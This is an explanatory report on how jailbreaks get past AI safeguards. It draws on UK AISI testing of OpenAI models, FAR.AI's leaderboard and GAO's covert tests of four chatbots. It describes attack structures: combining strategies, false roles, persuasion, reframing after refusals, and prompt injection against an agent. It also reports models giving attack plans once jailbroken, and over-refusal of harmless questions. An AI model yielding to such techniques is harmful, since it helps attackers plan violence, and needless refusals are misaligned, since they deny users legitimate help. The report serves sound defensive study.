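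An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would need a lot of them. If half of the 660,000 queries set off the classifier and the company bans an account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts, and the company could look for similarities between them. An existing jailbreak is harder to catch this way, because using it may take only a few requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against this particular attack.

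### Traffic and subjects outside the filter

A classifier can also fail because of faults in the software around it. During the first bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a mistake in its own system had let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A longer lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by its human contractors. Tests of how well a classifier recognises harm can't reveal that it is off on some platforms.

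The classifiers in Anthropic's two papers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June 2026, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 also limited its use for cybersecurity, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic still relies on the model itself to refuse many other harmful requests. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, after a long conversation, produced an 11-page plan for a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting. A classifier trained to recognise weapons content is not designed to block such a plan. One conversation is not enough to estimate a success rate, and it is unclear how much the plan would add to what a political consultant already knows.

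## OpenAI's safeguards under repeated government testing

Since May 2025, OpenAI has let the UK government's AI Security Institute repeatedly attack its safeguards, in addition to using private testers. The institute reports the jailbreaks it finds, OpenAI repairs the safeguards, and the institute tests them again. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on that model.

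### Inside access to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The first rounds covered ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and GPT-5, released in July and August 2025 respectively. The institute tried to find universal jailbreaks for the safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, versions of the models with some refusals removed, and access to the reasoning that its classifiers write out while judging a conversation. OpenAI also switched off certain other protections during the tests, including the system that bans accounts.

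Testers who can see the classifiers' reasoning can learn why an attempt failed, which gives them a much better idea of what to try next. Using a model that rarely refuses, they can test separately whether the classifiers catch answers the model should have withheld. With bans switched off, they can keep testing after hundreds of failed attempts.

The institute's tests are stricter than any an outsider could run on the finished product, so a jailbreak the institute finds in a few hours might take an outsider far longer.

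Between May and August, OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute. Some described universal jailbreaks that got past the classifiers. Others described configuration mistakes in the product that let harmful material in or out without triggering any classifier, much like the fault that briefly exposed blocked text in Anthropic's first bounty. OpenAI changed its software, corrected how it enforced its rules and trained some classifiers further. The two teams met about once a week.

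The institute concluded that the whole system had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. However, the ban system was off during the tests, so the testers could count the warnings but not measure how quickly OpenAI would have acted on them.

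The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and found two. Other protections at first seemed to make them useless to an attacker, but the center then combined them with a prompt injection. In about half of attempts, the combination could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Jailbreaks have been harder to fix, because a repair that stops one often leaves similar ones working.

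### Six hours for GPT-5.5

By the spring of 2026 the institute was also testing OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. It found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Experts took six hours to develop the jailbreak, which also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

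OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April without that check.

OpenAI also had outside experts attack the repaired safeguards, and reports that the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that those experts had found and OpenAI had verified. This is some evidence that the repairs worked, but a repair should at least block known attacks. The result doesn't show how much longer the institute's team would have needed to find another jailbreak.

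The biology safeguards in the same release worked better. Persistent experts could make the model itself fail, but the classifier that reasons about OpenAI's rules identified the jailbreaks that mattered most.

### New jailbreaks in every round for GPT-5.6

OpenAI prepared much more heavily for GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip.

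OpenAI ran the best of these jailbreaks on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, to see how much damage it could do. With blocking switched off, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. By contrast, the disguises that Anthropic's testers used on Claude Opus 4 made that model much less competent. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after repairs.

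The fall from 83.0% to 10.0% is less impressive than it looks, because a task can involve hundreds of actions and the safeguards can interrupt any of them. If each action has the same independent chance of getting through, then for a task of *n* actions:

P(no action is blocked) = P(one action gets through)ⁿ

If a task takes 200 actions and each independently has a 99% chance of getting past the safeguard, the whole task has about a 13% chance of getting through. That is close to the share of otherwise solvable tasks that were still completed despite OpenAI's blocking (10.0 / 83.0, or 12%). So a safeguard that catches only one harmful action in a hundred can stop most long tasks. But with a good universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, since whatever gets past the classifier at the first step may also get past it at all the others.

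The institute found jailbreaks of this more dangerous kind. In every round up to the launch, it got past the cybersecurity safeguards with universal jailbreaks, including some that let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find one, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as before on public tests of offensive skill. The testers again had privileged access, which included seeing the classifiers' reasoning, the exact wording of the rules and, immediately, how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

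Before the launch, OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked on defences against them. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its expectation deserves more weight than the drop to zero in OpenAI's own test, because the institute kept finding new attacks after each set of repairs. OpenAI's test measured one known attack after the company had repaired the safeguards against it.

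Cybersecurity may also be harder to police than biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's classifiers caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological material but 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material. Defenders and attackers both need to find weaknesses in software, and they often ask for help in similar words.

### What changed for GPT-6 Astra

Successful jailbreaks became potentially more serious with the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

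OpenAI put much of its effort into making the model itself refuse jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tested jailbreaks involving biology and violence, and later added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the tests. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that each model resisted without its surrounding classifiers.

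| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The comparison favors the newer models. OpenAI had other AI systems write the prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. A new model with different weaknesses could do better on the same prompts without being harder to jailbreak with new ones. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacking system it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, and those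 attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, repeated jailbreak attempts can still succeed. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, at least one would work over 99% of the time. OpenAI therefore still needs safeguards that respond to repeated attempts.

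The classifiers that read the model's internal activity, similar in principle to Anthropic's probes, first appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra. OpenAI kept them for Astra and improved the safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, which can expose a harmful project that a user has split into harmless-looking steps.

OpenAI also changed how it treats suspicious accounts. If OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows, and OpenAI's monitoring covers more context. This makes repeated probing harder for an attacker if OpenAI identifies the right accounts. A legitimate researcher with an unusual pattern of questions may also face the stricter limits.

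Ordinary users also face tight restrictions on work that defenders need. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved security workers, it completed 92%. Much of the protection against misuse therefore comes from withholding a useful ability from most people rather than from getting better at telling good intentions from bad ones.

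OpenAI replayed older jailbreaks against Astra and found that the cybersecurity ones no longer produced working exploits on its benchmark. The safeguards section of Astra's system card covers testing by OpenAI and the four private firms, but it reports no test by the UK institute. This is a significant gap because the institute had broken the previous model's safeguards in every round, and a refusal rate on prepared prompts can't replace another attempt by the same testers.

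The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, less than eleven weeks after the earlier Astra's release. The 91.5% figure is for the earlier Astra and can't be assumed to apply to the new models. OpenAI also has to train and tune a separate set of classifiers that read internal activity for each model, because the patterns differ between models.

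### Strong safeguards come from effort, not capability

OpenAI's difficulties are common. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Protection was uneven even within a single subject, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

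The institute found only a weak straight-line relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents, so the result may not apply exactly to universal jailbreaks in a chat. The institute's explanation is that safeguards are strong mostly where companies have spent time and money on them.

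OpenAI's later results fit this explanation well. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but resisted only slightly more of the cybersecurity jailbreaks (59.0% against 57.0%). The large gain came with the GPT-6 models, after OpenAI changed its training. GPT-6 Luna resisted 87.5%, although it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's main tests of biological capability. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including harmless ones.

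The link with effort is encouraging because a company can decide to improve its safeguards. But it also means nobody can assume that a new model is safer because it is smarter, or that good protection in biology extends to fraud or hacking.

### What expert hours measure

The institute's best-known sign of progress is that the expert work needed to jailbreak leading systems on biology rose 40-fold, from ten minutes for an earlier system to more than seven hours for a later one. But the earlier system was jailbroken through a weakness that was already public, while the later one required a new jailbreak. The later system's resistance to an easy, known attack is a valuable improvement, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder.

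A single search also depends on luck. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour they work. One search that took six hours, as with GPT-5.5, would then be compatible with a true average of anywhere from under two hours to more than 200, using the usual 95% range. Luck is a poorer explanation for the 40-fold difference. If both systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time:

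1 / (1 + 40) ≈ 0.024

However, the institute presented that pair as an example of progress, and other pairs might show a smaller change or none. The drop from seven hours to six for GPT-5.5 also doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards got worse. The subject was different, and the testers may have improved, having by then spent up to a year learning how OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Expert hours are most useful for judging how easily a skilled attacker would find a first jailbreak, and much less useful for judging how easily others could use it afterwards. If someone spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 100 others, the work averages about four minutes per person. The others don't need the inventor's skill, which is why the first system in the institute's comparison took ten minutes to jailbreak. How long a jailbreak keeps working after it becomes known depends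 on how quickly the company notices and fixes the weakness, and this may matter more than how long the jailbreak took to find.

Hours of human work also leave out computing, which a price in dollars can include. Software like the institute's automated attack can run with little human attention once built. A count of hours also leaves out how many warnings the search set off. Seven hours on one account with few warnings are more dangerous than seven hours with a thousand, at least if the company acts on them. The institute reported that late jailbreaks of GPT-5 caused a large number of warnings. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 give the time but not the number of warnings, so it is hard to tell whether an attacker with an ordinary account would have kept access long enough to finish.

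## The cost of jailbreaking four leading models

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between companies, because different people attack different products under different conditions. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison that largely avoids this problem (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It attacked four American companies' leading models with the same jailbreaks and calculated what it cost to find one that worked reliably. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

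### Combining known tricks

FAR.AI took most of its material from published research, code repositories and online forums, and added a few tricks of its own. It adapted the public prompts instead of copying them, because companies often block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak. This gave it 67 building blocks of four kinds:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request
- 21 augmentations, which make the model more likely to go along with it
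- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text or turn it into another medium
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages for use after the model's first reply

In the bookshop, a customer might ask for the murderer's name as part of a quiz (a core strategy), claim to be the proofreader (an augmentation), write in Latin (a transformation) and then ask for more detail (a follow-up). Almost none of the building blocks worked alone, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective ones resembled ordinary persuasion more than a technical attack.

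The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, of which FAR.AI tested 1,500. Software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester assembled the other 500 from blocks that tend to work well. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the tester couldn't just repeat the best one.

The 360 harmful goals were split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. Outside specialists reviewed the technical questions and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has more legitimate uses.

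Trying every combination on every goal and all four models would have taken more than two million requests, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tested the remaining combinations on all 72 goals and counted those that succeeded on at least three-quarters as universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so this shortcut probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

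### How FAR.AI judged the answers

A small OpenAI model checked whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the original goal, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer passed all three checks. This excluded answers that began agreeably but then gave only safety advice.

Five members of FAR.AI's team marked 600 answers by hand to check the software. Its labels matched theirs 89.0% of the time. It counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. The agreement figure is slightly inflated because the team rechecked only the 84 answers on which people and software had disagreed, so corrections could only raise agreement from its initial 86.0%.

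The published counts of jailbreaks are probably too low because the software missed some successes. The problem was worst in biology, where it missed 20 of 60 successes. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and never count as universal. The misses were probably spread less evenly across jailbreaks, since ten did reach the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in another domain.

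### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

The table counts a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
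| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Since 63 in 1,000 combinations worked on Grok, someone choosing at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak. For Gemini, where 18 in 1,000 worked, it would take about 56, although with so few successes the true average could be anywhere from about 35 to 88. FAR.AI calculated its average costs by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. That works out at about $3.65 per combination for Grok and $5 for Gemini, so a Gemini jailbreak cost more mainly because working ones were rarer.

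Finding none in 1,000 tries doesn't prove that none exist. If *p* is the share of all combinations that are universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them all is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

At 95% confidence, the true share of combinations that jailbreak Claude or GPT could be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330. That is far below Gemini's rate, so chance can't explain the gap. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

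Of the expert-guided combinations, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Per try, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert reused the same effective building blocks, so these combinations do not represent hundreds of separate weaknesses. Both methods also tended to do best on the same models and domains. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Expertise mostly made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already found, and it produced more jailbreaks that worked in three or more domains.

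Grok 4.5 was not safer overall than Grok 4.3. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more in total for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks in either, so the gap between the companies predates their latest models.

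When FAR.AI put each goal to the models ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 180 technical questions, seven of them radiological or nuclear. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one, and Claude on none. No model answered any of the openly malicious requests. With a jailbreak, however, The Cognitive Revolution reports that those requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. When FAR.AI asked the models to classify the goals, they marked or blocked almost every one as harmful, so they had not overlooked the danger.

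### The full cost model

An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be confident that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate:

cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

They imagine an attacker who tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The survivors get a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. If a share *s* of combinations survives the short test, the average number of requests per combination is:

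8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

If one combination in ten survives, this comes to 17.5 requests instead of 103.

The correction for near-duplicates raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. Ten versions of the proofreader's claim exploit the same weakness. The correction is debatable, because a purely random search finds one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. It makes more sense as an allowance for repairs, since a company could block all ten versions at once.

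| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosive | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | above $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is above $14,200 in every domain.

The full cost model gives the price of one tested jailbreak for a chosen subject, which depends on how efficiently the attacker works. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. When FAR.AI varied the length and strictness of the short test, the prices changed a lot, but jailbreaking Gemini always cost roughly two to four times as much as jailbreaking Grok, and the other two models cost far more than either.

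The ranking of domains is less reliable. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with a simple average of $24 per jailbreak. In the full model, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok.

The $14,200 figure is the least certain of all because nobody actually paid it. It estimates the average cost of a search if working jailbreaks were as common as the data allow. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much, but at a rate of 0.3%, about one in four attackers would succeed within 100 tries. The minimum is also the same for an attacker who skips the short test, even though that attacker should have to send many more requests per combination. The figure is best read as "thousands of dollars, at least".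 FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread holds for Grok, but for Gemini the simple averages give a factor of about 50.

These prices exclude wages, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, and accounts lost to bans. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

### What the test left out

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks because methods that adapt to the model's replies, such as the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, would have cost too much to run on this scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result therefore doesn't conflict with the institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which a contributor to the leaderboard co-wrote, also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave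 thinks a determined expert could break the strongest models in weeks.

Adaptive attacks might also change the gaps between models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 closed models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant to single-message attacks, which succeeded 2.2% and 2.7% of the time. Over several turns, those rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models became harder to attack.

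FAR.AI reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, which let customers write the system prompt and invent earlier turns of the conversation. Website users can't do either, so some combinations would not work there. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and a more recent one in which the loss almost disappeared in newer models.

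Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is true, and FAR.AI says much the same about its own test, but Shah's reply doesn't explain why the same attacks got so much further with Gemini than with Claude. SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

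More seriously, the leaderboard doesn't measure whether models answer harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Gleave himself says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and passed him to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreaks, and on answering harmless ones.

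### A choice or a limit of technology

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires a company's defences to stop every known or easily discovered combination of these building blocks from reliably getting detailed help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a model to pass before they buy it, though passing does not certify that the model is secure.

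FAR.AI recommends defences that other companies already use, including input and output filters, monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training the model to put the company's instructions above the user's. Gleave would start with a monitor that reads the reasoning, because a jailbroken model usually still writes there what it is about to do. FAR.AI concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", because these defences already exist.

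The best evidence for this comes from requests that the companies' systems blocked before the model wrote anything. The table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests blocked this way, averaged over the technical goals and the openly malicious ones.

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosive | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
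| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82 | 39 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Google and SpaceXAI both filter biology heavily, and it is the only domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. Even allowing for successful jailbreaks the software missed, this suggests that both companies know how to protect a domain but have not done the same for the other domains.

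Filters of this kind explain only part of the results. OpenAI's filters blocked almost no chemical requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking in chemistry, presumably because of its training or checks on its answers. SpaceXAI's filters blocked 39% of chemical requests, but under the full cost model, chemistry was still the cheapest domain for jailbreaking Grok.

Gleave gives two reasons why biology came first. The first is that the companies' voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards take about a year to prepare. The second is that dangerous requests are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. International conventions publish the names of chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive information is about manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. This is a real technical difficulty, but Anthropic and OpenAI overcame it for these attacks. The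 leaderboard can't show how many harmless chemistry questions they block as a result.

Later rankings support FAR.AI's claim. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, found in July that flagship models had similar capabilities but security scores ranging from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's order. But a later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 in third place, with 93.31. If that score reflects better safeguards and not just familiarity with the test, SpaceXAI closed most of the gap within months.

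Google has also released newer models. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so these figures can't show how far Google has improved since July, but OpenAI still had a clear lead.

Some improvements may need little investment. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks over several turns was almost 45 percentage points lower when Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode was switched on. Nobody has published what the four companies spend on safeguards, so the role of investment can only be inferred from results. That inference is convincing for simple, fixed attacks, but it doesn't show that more money would stop the adaptive attacks that still defeat the best-defended models.

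### The weakest model

FAR.AI argued in its launch statement that frontier AI systems are only as safe as the weakest one, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. There is some evidence that dangerous users use several assistants. Researchers at Cambridge found that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and had trained other cells in jailbreaking. They could clearly have switched assistants when one refused, though the finding doesn't show that they did.

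Taken literally, though, the argument makes the leaderboard almost irrelevant, because the weakest models are not on it. FAR.AI left out open-weight models, which people can run without the company's filters or account bans. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, says these are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this Chinese model gave harmful help on 0.3% of plain requests and on up to 99.4% with a simple jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked on it unchanged.

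Some attackers don't need a jailbreak. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Californian startup, Abliteration, that offers a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with many of its safeguards removed. If the risk depended only on the weakest available model, making Grok as secure as Claude would not reduce it while such products exist.

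Strengthening Grok's safeguards would reduce the danger if Grok can give attackers better help than open models can. Attackers want the most useful answer for the least trouble, so a poorly protected model adds to the danger to the extent that it is more capable than the unprotected alternatives. The leaderboard doesn't measure differences in capability, and F5 Labs reports that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Safeguards also slow attackers down and may expose them to the company's monitoring, even if another model would eventually have helped them.

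The weakest model limits how much protection any one company can provide, but the other companies' safeguards are still useful. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI, which has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, plans to add these models to the leaderboard under a separate standard.

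## Covert tests of consumer chatbots by US investigators

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked these models as specialists, through programming interfaces or with help from the companies. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. All four assistants refused requests but eventually supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

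### Four assistants, two scenarios

GAO selected the four most-used assistants as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. It randomly assigned two assistants to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which result.

Brinsa (2026), a consultant, describes the tests in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, an account of the full report. The investigators invented customers with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from academic studies and two research organisations, which failed on all four assistants. They then improvised follow-up messages in response to each assistant's answers. They started with free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO had decided to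 end each test once the assistant produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

Investigators jailbroke each of the four assistants in under 12 hours, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. They succeeded with common techniques, which GAO has not published. The prewritten prompts failed, which fits FAR.AI's experience that companies often block the exact wording of a known jailbreak. A test using only those prompts would have found no successful jailbreaks.

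GAO called information viable if someone could probably use it to plan and carry out an attack. Brinsa reports that the investigators checked this by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations and looked into whether buying the materials would alert the authorities. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step.

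The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans also contained mistakes, including roads in the wrong place in one case and an overlooked obstacle in another, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Even so, GAO's checks provided better evidence of danger than most jailbreak tests do. FAR.AI, for example, used software to look for harmful details without checking whether they were correct.

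### Refusals that cost the user nothing

The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform. According to FedScoop, one company told GAO that its chatbot gave harmless answers to about a third of more than 300 prompts, refused another third and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. Despite the refusals, the investigators still got what they were looking for.

A refusal withholds one answer. The user keeps the account and has learned something about which requests the assistant will turn down. In the bookshop, a customer who can't get the murderer's name may ask again, ask as the proofreader, or ask which characters appear in the sequel. Simply repeating the question takes advantage of the variation in a model's answers. Reframing it can do more, because the customer drops the versions that failed and builds on whatever got a partial reply. If *p*₁ is the chance that the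 first attempt succeeds, *p*₂ the chance for the second attempt if the first has failed, and so on, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose the first attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success. If later attempts are no better, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 10%. If the user learns enough from each refusal to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, the total rises to 43%. The assistant doesn't learn at the same rate, since the user can usually open a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier refusals.

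Account suspension is meant to deter repeated attempts. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Unlike the UK institute's testers, GAO's investigators had no exemption from bans, but they already had the information by the time the companies acted, so enforcement prevented none of the four results.

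OpenAI's own review shows how a conversation can go wrong even when almost every answer in it looks acceptable. According to Brinsa, OpenAI examined 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. That 0.9% failure rate would be excellent on most benchmarks, but if failures were independent, a user who sent 75 messages would have about an even chance of getting at least one such response.

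A better output filter could have stopped the plan if all the useful information was in the three bad answers. But if much of it was in the 322 answers that met OpenAI's policy, a filter that judges one answer at a time would have let it through.

### A purpose the assistant cannot check

Anthropic accepted in its reply to GAO that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, Mascaro reports. How much should an assistant believe a user who claims to be, say, a safety inspector? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

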